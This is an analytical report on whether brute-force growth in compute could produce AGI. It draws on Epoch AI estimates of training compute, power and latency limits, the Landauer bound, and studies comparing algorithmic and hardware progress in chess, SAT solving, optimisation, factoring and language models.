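Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. The speed of each chip grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips in a training run by 1.69, and the length of a run by 1.53. By this method too, faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth, and their speed rose at the pace of Moore's law. The rest came from using more chips for longer, which requires more money but not better chips.

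The fivefold trend may already be slowing. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, so OpenAI's largest known run grew about 50-fold in three and a half years, or threefold a year. Epoch AI has had little data on the leading companies' models since early 2025, and OpenAI is only one company. Still, another decade of fivefold annual growth is a generous assumption in favor of the brute-force argument.

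### How computation gets cheaper

To measure price-performance, Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. The 90% interval for its growth rate is 1.36 to 1.66 times a year. Price-performance hardly changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys 37 times as much computing power. Over nine years, that is also about 1.49 times a year.

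A January 2026 study by Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and Thompson, described in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers. Both rates are faster than Moore's law. Heffernan attributes the gains mainly to circuits specialised for the multiplications that neural networks use, and to arithmetic on shorter numbers, rather than to transistor density.

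Chips can gain speed by using shorter numbers, but not for long. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number is a single bit. Epoch AI's price-performance measure leaves this gain out because it multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers. The FLOP a dollar buys can therefore grow faster than 1.49 times a year for a while, but researchers must also work out how to train networks at such low precision.

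Prices also depend on the seller's profit margin. Google's TPU v6e chip offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, partly because Google pays roughly what the chip costs to make, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large margin. If competition removed that margin, buyers would get a one-time gain equal to about two years of progress. Prices can also rise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026, when demand exceeded supply.

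### When spending stops rising

Spending on computing showed no sign of levelling off in late 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, a figure growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. But the industry's investment in chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. According to a Wall Street Journal comparison cited in Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*, AI investment in 2026 alone takes a larger share of the US economy than the entire Apollo programme did.

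A simple extrapolation shows when the growth in training costs must end. If the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2026 and the cost rises 3.5 times a year, one run will cost $1 trillion in about five and a half years and more than the present gross world product in just over nine. AI could make the world economy much larger by then, but a forecaster who relies on this assumes AI will already have transformed the economy.

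Growth could slow sooner because the leading AI companies can increase their share of the world's AI computing power only so far. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of it, so they could grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If their share starts at 20% and their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, they would use about 80% of the total after five years. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple from there would require total investment to more than double every year, which it considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

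If spending stays level, computing power keeps growing because buyers add new chips to the ones they have. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was new by the end of the year. Suppose buyers then spend the same amount every year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much as the year before. In the first year they add 2/3 × 1.49 ≈ 1 times the existing stock, which doubles it. The stock grows by a factor of 1.7 in the second year and 1.6 in the third, and this factor gradually falls towards 1.49. Growth slows somewhat faster than this because old chips wear out.

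A developer could also devote more of its chips to one training run, but only until the run uses all of them. After that, if the developer's budget stays flat, the run's computing power can grow only through better price-performance. That improvement may also depend on spending, since sales of current chips pay for the design of new ones and the factories that make them.

### Electricity and chips

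In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that, if someone was willing to pay, a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity would be the first constraint. To reach that size by the end of 2030 from Astra's 10²⁷ FLOP, training compute would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

Its calculation started with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But chips would be four times as energy-efficient by then, using shorter numbers would double the efficiency again, and the run would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

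A single site with 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A developer that spread the work across many US data centres might obtain 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI expected chip production to set a similar limit, with the equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s potentially available for one run, enough for 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Power supply has since grown faster than that analysis expected. The analysis put the power available to all US AI data centres in 2030 at about 30 gigawatts, but Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* now expects them to use 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Many companies build their own power stations instead of waiting for a grid connection. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres, though companies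 may never build all of it. The United States generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, so AI's electricity use can still grow, but probably by tens of times rather than thousands.

Existing hardware could support much larger runs than Astra. SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known data centre by computing power, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If each H100 equivalent averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, as in Llama's training, Colossus 2 could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months. At the same rate, all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, equivalent to about 20 million H100s, could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year if somebody could connect them all and use them only for one run.

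### How long a run can last

Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, but they may soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months waste money, and that the largest runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

The reason is that a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline and can't upgrade during the run. If a run lasts T years, and computation becomes g times as productive with each year of waiting, the result is proportional to

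T × g⁻ᵀ

This is largest when T = 1/ln(g). Epoch AI uses yearly gains of threefold from algorithms and 1.35-fold from hardware. Multiplying them gives g ≈ 4.05, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Most of that pressure to wait comes from improvements in algorithms, which the brute-force argument holds fixed. With g = 1.35 the best run length is 3.3 years, and with the newer rate of 1.49 it is 2.5 years. Without new algorithms, developers could therefore run their machines eight or ten times as long as OpenAI ran Astra's, which would increase the total computation by at most about a factor of ten.

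Delays inside the computer set a firmer limit. Training by gradient descent is a sequence of updates, each depending on the one before. For every update, data must pass forward and back through all the network's layers, which takes some minimum time however many chips share the work. Developers compensate by processing more text in each update. But beyond a certain amount, called the critical batch size, extra text barely improves the update, so a larger model needs more updates in sequence.

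Epoch AI calls the resulting limit the latency wall. It estimates that on 2024 hardware, no training run of reasonable length could exceed 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. Faster connections between chips or a different network layout would raise the limit. So would a way to learn efficiently from larger batches, but that would be an improvement in algorithms. The supply of data also limits the size of a run. Epoch AI estimates that the text, images and video available by 2030 could support a run of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

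### Years to each target

The table shows how long it would take to get from 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to three larger amounts if each growth rate continued unchanged. The first, 10³⁰, is a thousand times Astra's training compute. The second, 10³⁶, is Davidson's central estimate for automating all cognitive work with 2022 algorithms, and the third, 10⁴¹, is Cotra's evolution anchor.

| Training run | Doubling every two years | 1.49 times a year | 5 times a year |
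|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 20 years (2046) | 17 years (2044) | 4 years (2031) |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 60 years (2086) | 52 years (2078) | 13 years (2039) |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP | 93 years (2119) | 81 years (2107) | 20 years (2046) |

Uncertainty about the starting point makes little difference. If the count started from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, reaching 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 95, 83 and 20 years at the three growth rates. The growth rate matters more. Epoch AI earlier estimated that price-performance grows 1.35 times a year. At that rate, reaching 10³⁶ FLOP from the original starting point would take 69 years, and reaching 10⁴¹ would take 107.

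Only the 10³⁰ row is within the known limits on training. Reaching 10³⁰ by 2031 would require a training run costing up to about $180 billion, if hardware improves by a factor of 1.49 a year and higher spending supplies the rest of the increase. That is five times as much compute as Epoch AI thought likely to be feasible by 2030, but it is within the more optimistic estimates for power and chips. The slower dates for 10³⁰ are probably too late, because they assume that nobody spends more on a run than OpenAI spent on Astra.

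Reaching the larger targets by the fast dates would require an economy unlike today's. Hardware that improves by a factor of 1.49 each year supplies a factor of about 170 in 13 years. Spending would have to grow by the remaining factor of six million, bringing the cost of the run to about 60 times the present gross world product. Reaching 10⁴¹ FLOP in 20 years would cost more than 300,000 times gross world product.

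The slow dates are based on a flat budget, which avoids this problem, but they depend on chips improving at the same rate for 50 to 90 years. A run of 10³⁶ FLOP is also at least 10,000 times larger than the latency wall allows, though that wall applies to training one network by gradient descent. Re-running evolution has its own speed limit, because each generation has to follow the last.

### Landauer's limit

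Physics also restricts how much computation a given amount of energy can buy. When a computer erases a bit, it sets the bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. Two possible states become one, which reduces the disorder, or entropy, inside the machine. Total entropy can't fall, so the machine must release at least a certain amount of heat into its surroundings. Landauer's principle gives the minimum as

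energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can pay for roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because the answer doesn't determine the inputs. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result loses 8 bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) therefore assumes 10 erasures per FLOP, which puts the limit at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. It puts current chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves about 6.5 orders of magnitude of room for improvement. If a FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, as Erdil assumed when he estimated how much computation evolution could have done, 4.5 to 5.5 orders of magnitude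 remain.

Chips of the present kind can achieve much less of this improvement. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that they can become about 200 times as efficient. The efficiency of AI chips improved about 1.28 times a year between 2010 and 2024. At that pace, they would achieve the 200-fold improvement in just over 20 years, while reaching Landauer's limit would take about 60. Reversible computers, which keep enough information to undo each step, could in principle go beyond the limit because they do not have to erase anything.

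Actual training runs are less efficient than 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Infobae estimates that 400,000 chips like Astra's would need 1.2 gigawatts including cooling, so Astra's 100,000 needed about 0.3 gigawatts. Over 90 to 120 days, they would have used about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ joules, which gives an efficiency of about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. The gap is probably due to the power used by cooling and other equipment, the time chips spend waiting for data, and the use of higher-precision numbers than those used to reach the highest advertised speeds.

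The next table applies three levels of efficiency to a nine-month run. The middle column assumes the whole system becomes 200 times as efficient as Astra's.

| Training run | Power at Astra's efficiency | Power at 200 times that efficiency | Power at Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 100 gigawatts | 0.5 gigawatts | 1.4 kilowatts |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 100 million gigawatts | 500,000 gigawatts | 1.4 gigawatts |
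| 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10 trillion gigawatts | 50 billion gigawatts | 140,000 gigawatts |

At Astra's efficiency, a run of 10³⁶ FLOP would use most of the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun during those nine months. With the best present chips, it would still need about 1,000 times the average US electricity supply. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost about $170 trillion, more than gross world product. The date of 2078 in the table of years isn't credible for such chips, because the price of a FLOP can't keep falling once the run's electricity costs more than the buyer's whole budget.

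A run of 10⁴¹ FLOP would need about 300 times the average US electricity supply even at Landauer's limit. Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could expand the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold, and that collecting all the Sun's output in space could increase it another billion-fold. So physics doesn't rule out 10⁴¹ FLOP. But supplying it would require new kinds of computer and an energy system far beyond anything now planned, and it is hard to see how people would build all that without any new ideas about AI.

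### Which requirements are in reach

Hardware as fast as a human brain already exists, according to every estimate in the earlier comparison. Colossus 2 could also perform the 10²⁸ FLOP of Cotra's lifetime anchor in a little over six months.

The 10³¹ FLOP of her short-horizon network, four orders of magnitude above Astra, is harder to reach but realistic. If developers became willing to spend $100 billion on one run, the extra spending would cover two of those orders of magnitude, and price-performance growing 1.49 times a year would cover the other two in about 12 years. Chips 200 times as efficient as Astra's could complete the run in nine months with about 5 gigawatts. With smaller efficiency gains, the run would need more power or more time. The main technical doubt is latency, because 10³¹ FLOP lies between Epoch AI's lower and upper estimates for the latency wall.

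Foreseeable hardware could not supply the requirement of about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP given by both Cotra's medium-horizon network and the worked example of the Direct Approach. Even with chips 200 times as efficient, a nine-month run would take some 16,000 gigawatts, more than 30 times the average US supply. A run of two and a half years would still take about ten times that supply. The requirement also exceeds the upper estimate for the latency wall by a factor of 300. Davidson's 10³⁶, the long-horizon network's 10³⁸ and the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ are even further out of reach.

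Hardware alone might therefore supply 10³¹ FLOP, which by Cotra's estimates has about a 25% chance of being enough, but not the 10³⁸ FLOP needed for an 80% chance.

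## Algorithms against hardware in chess, optimisation and factoring

If hardware falls short, better algorithms could reduce the computing power needed. Their contribution to AI is hard to isolate because algorithms, chips and budgets have all changed at once. It is easier to isolate in some older fields of computing, where researchers can measure the effect of hardware by running an old program on a new machine, and the effect of software by running a new program on an old one.

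### Chess

Elo ratings measure chess players' strength on a common scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. Kasparov had a rating of about 2850 when Deep Blue beat him in 1997.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, looked for the slowest computer on which a modern program, Stockfish 8, could play as well as Kasparov. Stockfish played 10,000 simulated matches against older programs and slower versions of itself. Hippke slowed it down by limiting how many positions it could examine, then used old benchmarks to convert those limits into machine speeds. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions per second. A desktop PC with Intel's 486 chip ran at about 70 million in 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory.

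By Moravec's figure for Deep Blue, that is a more than 40,000-fold reduction in computing power. This overstates Stockfish's advantage, because a general-purpose computer needs many instructions to do what a specialised chess chip does in one step. Hippke estimates the advantage of modern chess programs at two to three orders of magnitude, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The advantage is smaller on computers older than the 486, which are too slow to do much with any program. Hippke left the memory at its modern size, so a real 486 might have played worse.

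Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports the reverse test. On a modern machine, the old program Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish, which showed that it was worse but not by how much. Hippke therefore compared two more closely matched programs, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing power to play equally well. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became only about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish.

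Stockfish 3 gained about 189 Elo points when it ran 8 times as fast. The gap between the two versions was 379 points in a public rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, so Hippke credits hardware with 30 to 50% of the progress. This is probably too high, because such ratings usually come from games on equal hardware. If these did, the gap is entirely due to software, and total progress is the gap plus the 189 points, which makes hardware's share 23 to 33%. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

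### The SAT time leap

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested old and new SAT solvers on old and new computers. A SAT solver looks for a way to make each variable in a logical formula true or false so that the whole formula is true. The researchers gave 200 such problems to three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem, first on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III chip and then on a 2019 computer. The table shows how many problems the solvers in each group solved on average.

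| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. But if each team could use its best solver of the three for each problem, the teams would tie at 124 problems solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

The table also shows that credit is hard to divide between hardware and software, because about half of the improvement appears only when both change. From a baseline of 53 problems solved, new hardware alone adds 27 and new software alone adds 41, but together they add 138. This may partly reflect the choice of problems, since many could have been just out of reach for either improvement alone. It may also be because programmers tune solvers for the machines of their day. MapleSat19, which won a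 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one. The old programs also varied widely in how much they gained from new hardware. One went from 37 problems to 93, and another only from 73 to 76.

### Linear and mixed-integer programming

Linear programming finds the values of some quantities that give the best result, such as the cheapest delivery plan, within limits that are all simple sums. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries, which usually makes the problem much harder. Companies sell software for both, so they have steadily backed progress.

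Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found that a modern processor ran the same old software about 20 times as fast as an 870-megahertz Pentium III. They then compared the fastest old solver for each problem with the fastest new one, running both on the modern processor. The new solvers were about 9 times as fast for linear programs and 50 times as fast for mixed-integer programs. Part of that gain depends on hardware, because the new solvers could use eight processor cores at once, while most of the old ones could use only one.

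The factor of 50 covers only problems that both generations could solve. In a standard collection of 240 mixed-integer problems, there were 149 that no old solver could solve, even with 24 hours on the modern machine. The new solvers typically solved these in less than two minutes. Koch and colleagues decline to give a single speed-up for the whole collection because it would depend on the time limit and the penalty for failing to solve a problem. They show that different choices give speed-up factors from 37 to more than 8,000.

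Other sources give far larger figures. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) puts the software gain for mixed-integer programs at 580,000-fold between 1991 and 2013, and the hardware gain at about 320,000-fold between 1993 and 2013. Koch's factor of 50 may be lower partly because of how unsolved problems were treated, but the periods also differ. According to earlier studies that Koch and colleagues summarise, the leading solver CPLEX became about 12 times as fast from 1997 to 2002, and only about 5 times as fast over the next ten years.

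Some of the early gains came from ideas that were already old. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a single release that made a commercial solver almost ten times as fast, chiefly by adding cutting planes, which are constraints that exclude fractional answers but no whole-number ones. Mathematicians had known of one important type, Gomory cuts, since the 1950s, and a chart in the book labels the jump in speed "Mining Theoretical Backlog".

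### From no gain to a trillionfold

In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that algorithms had improved far faster than processors in many areas, but its only evidence came from linear programming. The choice of fields matters because people tend to study the ones that have improved. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that mixed-integer programming attracted attention because it had already progressed, and that other optimisation problems improved less consistently.

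*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) examined chess and Go programs, SAT solvers, mixed-integer programming, factoring, physics simulations and several kinds of machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. The data were noisy, but progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year.

The broadest survey is by Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, who collected 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family contains the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. Sherry and Thompson did not run any programs. They compared how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n, in the worst case:

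improvement = steps the old algorithm needs at size n / steps the new algorithm needs at size n

One of the algorithm families finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. For a list of n numbers, the obvious method, from 1977, takes about n³ steps, and a method from 1982 takes about n. For a million numbers, that reduces the number of steps from about 10¹⁸ to about 10⁶, a trillionfold improvement in five years.

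This is far from typical. Just under half of the algorithm families barely improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone found a way to avoid an exponential number of steps. Better algorithms help more with larger inputs. The share of families that improved faster than hardware was 18% for inputs of a thousand items, 30% for a million and 43% for a billion. The median family improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at those sizes, and would have kept up with hardware only at about a trillion items.

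Sherry and Thompson found that individual algorithms improve in large, rare jumps, whereas Grace describes smooth curves. Both can be right, since a chess program or a commercial solver combines many small improvements, and a benchmark averages over many problems. Sherry and Thompson's survey also excludes approximate methods, and therefore neural networks, which rarely guarantee an exact answer.

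### Image recognition

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how little compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that made neural networks dominant in image recognition in 2012. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less for training, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the original training run only about 11 times cheaper over those seven years.

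The 44-fold gain depends somewhat on the starting point. AlexNet's developers trained it for longer than necessary, and the gain would be 30-fold if they had stopped after 62 passes through the images. The result also concerns a single task that networks had already mastered.

The next table collects the results that give separate factors for hardware and software. The hardware figure for image recognition is simply Moore's law.

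| Field and period | Gain from hardware | Gain from software | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 2013–2021 | 8 | 32 | Hippke |
| Linear programs, 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 | Koch and colleagues |
| Mixed-integer programs, 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 | Koch and colleagues |
| Mixed-integer programs, 1991–2013 | 320,000 (from 1993) | 580,000 | *Best Subset Selection* |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 11 | 44 | Hernandez and Brown |

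### Why computing power can still explain most of the progress

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) seems to support the opposite conclusion, although Neil Thompson also co-wrote the survey of algorithm families. It uses records from five fields to measure how closely performance was correlated with computing power. Computing power explains 88% of the variation in the strength of chess programs and 49% for Go. For the accuracy of US temperature forecasts, it explains 73 to 94%, depending on how many days ahead the forecast is made.

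The share is 87% for predicting protein shapes, but that figure comes from only five data points because hardly any of the research groups reported their computing power. It is 85% for BP's success in drilling for oil, after the paper removes the long-term trend towards harder wells.

These percentages do not conflict with the experiments, because they measure how closely performance tracks computing power, not how much of the progress came from hardware alone. Suppose that in some field computing power and the efficiency of algorithms both double every year, and performance depends only on their product. A statistical analysis could then attribute 100% of the variation in performance to computing power, even though half of the progress came from algorithms. Thompson and colleagues' analysis has no separate measure of algorithms, so it credits computing power with anything that improved in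 step with it. They acknowledge that computing power's share implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to harness it.

Their measure of computing power is also broader than hardware. For chess they use positions examined per second, which a better-written program can raise on the same machine. In every field, they count the computing power people actually used, including any gained by spending more. They estimate that AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, with a factor of 100 coming from better chips and a factor of 75 from using more processors.

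The two kinds of study largely agree on the direct effect of computing power. Thompson and colleagues find that chess programs gain 242 Elo points for every tenfold increase. The old version of Stockfish that Hippke tested gained 189 points from an eightfold increase, or about 210 per tenfold increase. In weather forecasting, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit. More computing power therefore improves results in these fields, but each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much computation as the one before.

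### The factoring records of 2026

In September 2026, AI agents helped break two factoring records, and the credit is especially hard to divide. The RSA challenge numbers are products of two large primes, published to test how hard it is to recover the primes. In 2020, a French and American team factored one with 829 binary digits, or bits. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), this took about 2,700 years of processor-core time, spread over tens of thousands of machines.

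The record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that Lu used the same open-source program as the 2020 team, CADO-NFS, and the same algorithm, the general number field sieve. With help from Cognition's Devin agents, he moved the most demanding parts to graphics chips (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. The run took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000. Lu estimates that he made sieving, the longest stage, about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known method.

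Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the agents in both cases adapted existing software to GPUs and ran it on idle machines.

The usual estimate of the work this algorithm needs to factor a number N is

work ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln N)¹ᐟ³ × (ln ln N)²ᐟ³)

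By this formula, an 862-bit number takes about 2.6 times as much work as an 829-bit one, and an 896-bit number about 6.7 times as much. Even at Epoch AI's older estimate of 1.35 times a year, a dollar bought about seven times as much computing power from AI chips in 2026 as in 2020, roughly enough to cover either increase. But the existing program could not use those chips for its heaviest work until someone rewrote it. People may also have had little reason to pay for a new record in the meantime.

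Swapping programs and machines doesn't settle whether the improvement came from software or hardware. The 2020 program gains nothing from a GPU it can't use, which suggests software, but the GPU code of 2026 is useless on the processor cores of 2020, which suggests hardware. Sherry and Thompson would not count the improvement as algorithmic progress, because they exclude GPU versions that do the same amount of work. A fairer test would be to run the 2026 code on GPUs from 2020. If it ran nearly as well, most of the improvement would be due to the programming.

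For the brute-force argument, it helps to distinguish changes that reduce the number of operations from those that only make each operation cheaper. Moving a fixed algorithm to cheaper chips lowers the cost of the computation but leaves the amount about the same, so it belongs with the premise about hardware, even though it takes skilled programming. If AI agents can do that programming, existing methods may be running on new chips sooner.

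Other moves to new hardware do change the algorithm. According to Koch and colleagues, no leading solver for linear programs used GPUs in 2020. GPUs suit dense tables of numbers better than the tables of mostly zeros that these solvers work with. *cuPDLPx* (2025) presents a GPU solver that uses a different kind of method from the standard ones and solved 382 of 383 test problems to moderate precision. It is hard to separate the contribution of the new chips from that of the new method, because each is much less useful without the other.

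### A problem with no fixed benchmark

Each of these measurements fixes a result, such as a chess rating or a level of accuracy, and compares how much computation different methods need to reach it. OpenAI notes that efficiency is easier to measure for sorting than for machine learning, because the difficulty of a sorting task is clearer. AGI has no agreed test and no agreed first success to use as a baseline.

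Koch and colleagues describe a linear program with 29 million variables, published in January 2008, that no solver could handle at the time. A solver first finished it in 2009, after 139 days, and later software on a larger machine took 16.5 hours. That is a 200-fold improvement since 2009, but the improvement since 2008 can't be calculated because there is no 2008 running time to compare. If present methods can't produce AGI at all, the improvement they need can't be expressed as a factor either.

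The older fields also give no typical rate of algorithmic progress that a forecaster could apply to AGI. Half of the algorithm families Sherry and Thompson studied barely improved, some of them perhaps because their algorithms were already as good as possible. AI algorithms seem unlikely to have reached that limit, since people learn from far less experience than neural networks do. But that doesn't guarantee that anyone will find better algorithms quickly.

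Large algorithmic savings are possible. Cotra's estimates of the computation needed for short-horizon and long-horizon networks differ by seven orders of magnitude, and software improvements made mixed-integer solvers nearly six orders of magnitude faster in 22 years. At the rate Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition, a saving of seven orders of magnitude would take about 31 years. Such savings don't lower a brute-force bound, which assumes a fixed method, but they suggest that the bound may greatly overstate the computation AGI will eventually need.

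## How fast algorithms have improved in language models

Companies hoping to reach AGI are now scaling up language models, and developers have published hundreds of these models since 2012. Researchers can compare old models with new ones to estimate how much training compute better methods have saved.

### Measuring the saving

Suppose an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP of training to reach a certain score on a test, and a new method needs only 2.5 × 10²³. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4 because it needs a quarter of the compute. If a developer spends the full 10²⁴ FLOP on the new method, the result should be as good as the old method would have produced with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the run's effective compute.

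The calculation assumes that a method cuts the computing power needed by the same factor in small and large training runs, but experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that some important methods cut it by a larger factor in larger runs.

Researchers can rarely afford to retrain old designs at modern sizes, so they mostly study existing models. They can track how the least compute needed to reach a fixed score falls over time. Or they can fit a formula that relates performance to compute and date, and use it to calculate how much less compute is needed each year.

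Algorithmic progress is the improvement left over after accounting for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists measure productivity, as the growth that extra capital and labour do not explain. The leftover improvement also includes the effect of anything else that got better at the same time, such as the quality of the training text.

### A formula with time in it

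Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted a formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. For each model they knew the size, the amount of training data, the date, and how well it predicted the text of Wikipedia articles or of an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They adapted the scaling law from DeepMind so that parameters and data become more productive every year:

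L = A/(N × eᵍᵗ)ᵅ + B/(D × eʰᵗ)ᵝ

As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, while t is the number of years since a reference date. A network with N parameters performs like an older one with N × eᵍᵗ parameters, and the same applies to data with the rate h. They left out the constant E because their data could not determine it well. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute doubles every

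ln 2/(g + h) years

The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months by this estimate, falling by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall by a factor of between 6.3 and 1.8.

Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about 22,000-fold. Ten years of Moore's law would give a 32-fold improvement. But developers also used about a million times as much actual compute by the end of that period as at the start, so measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms supplied only about 40% of the growth in effective compute.

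No two models in the data show a 22,000-fold saving, or even a 10,000-fold one. To observe one, somebody would have had to train an early design with an enormous amount of compute, and nobody did. As a check, Ho and colleagues tried the fixed-score method. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 15 months, but for GPT-2 and Gopher it halved every 6 or 7 months. The estimated rate of improvement therefore depends heavily on which model is matched.

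The best-known inventions of the period account for only part of the total. The transformer, the 2017 network design that most later language models use, contributed a factor of about 7, with an interval from 3 to 46. DeepMind's 2022 discovery that developers had been making networks too large for their data contributed another factor of 2 to 4. Multiplied together, these come to less than 30, which leaves a factor of several hundred for everything else.

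### Putting different tests on one scale

Recent models have outgrown most older tests, and older models score close to zero on the new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. They gave every model a capability and every test a difficulty, and assumed that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. Because many models took several of the same tests, the scores place all of them on a single scale. Ho and colleagues then related capability C to training compute F:

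C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since each generation contains several sizes that share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it every year by

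e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate depends on k, which comes from only twelve models. The yearly saving is 4-fold if k is taken from Llama 2 alone and 20-fold if it is taken from Llama 3.1 alone. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1-fold (no progress) and 50-fold.

### Catching up with existing models

The highest well-known figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The analysis applies the fixed-score method to models from 2023 to 2025, using an index that averages ten tests. For each of a dozen score levels, it tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach it. The median saving is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the levels with better data is about 60-fold.

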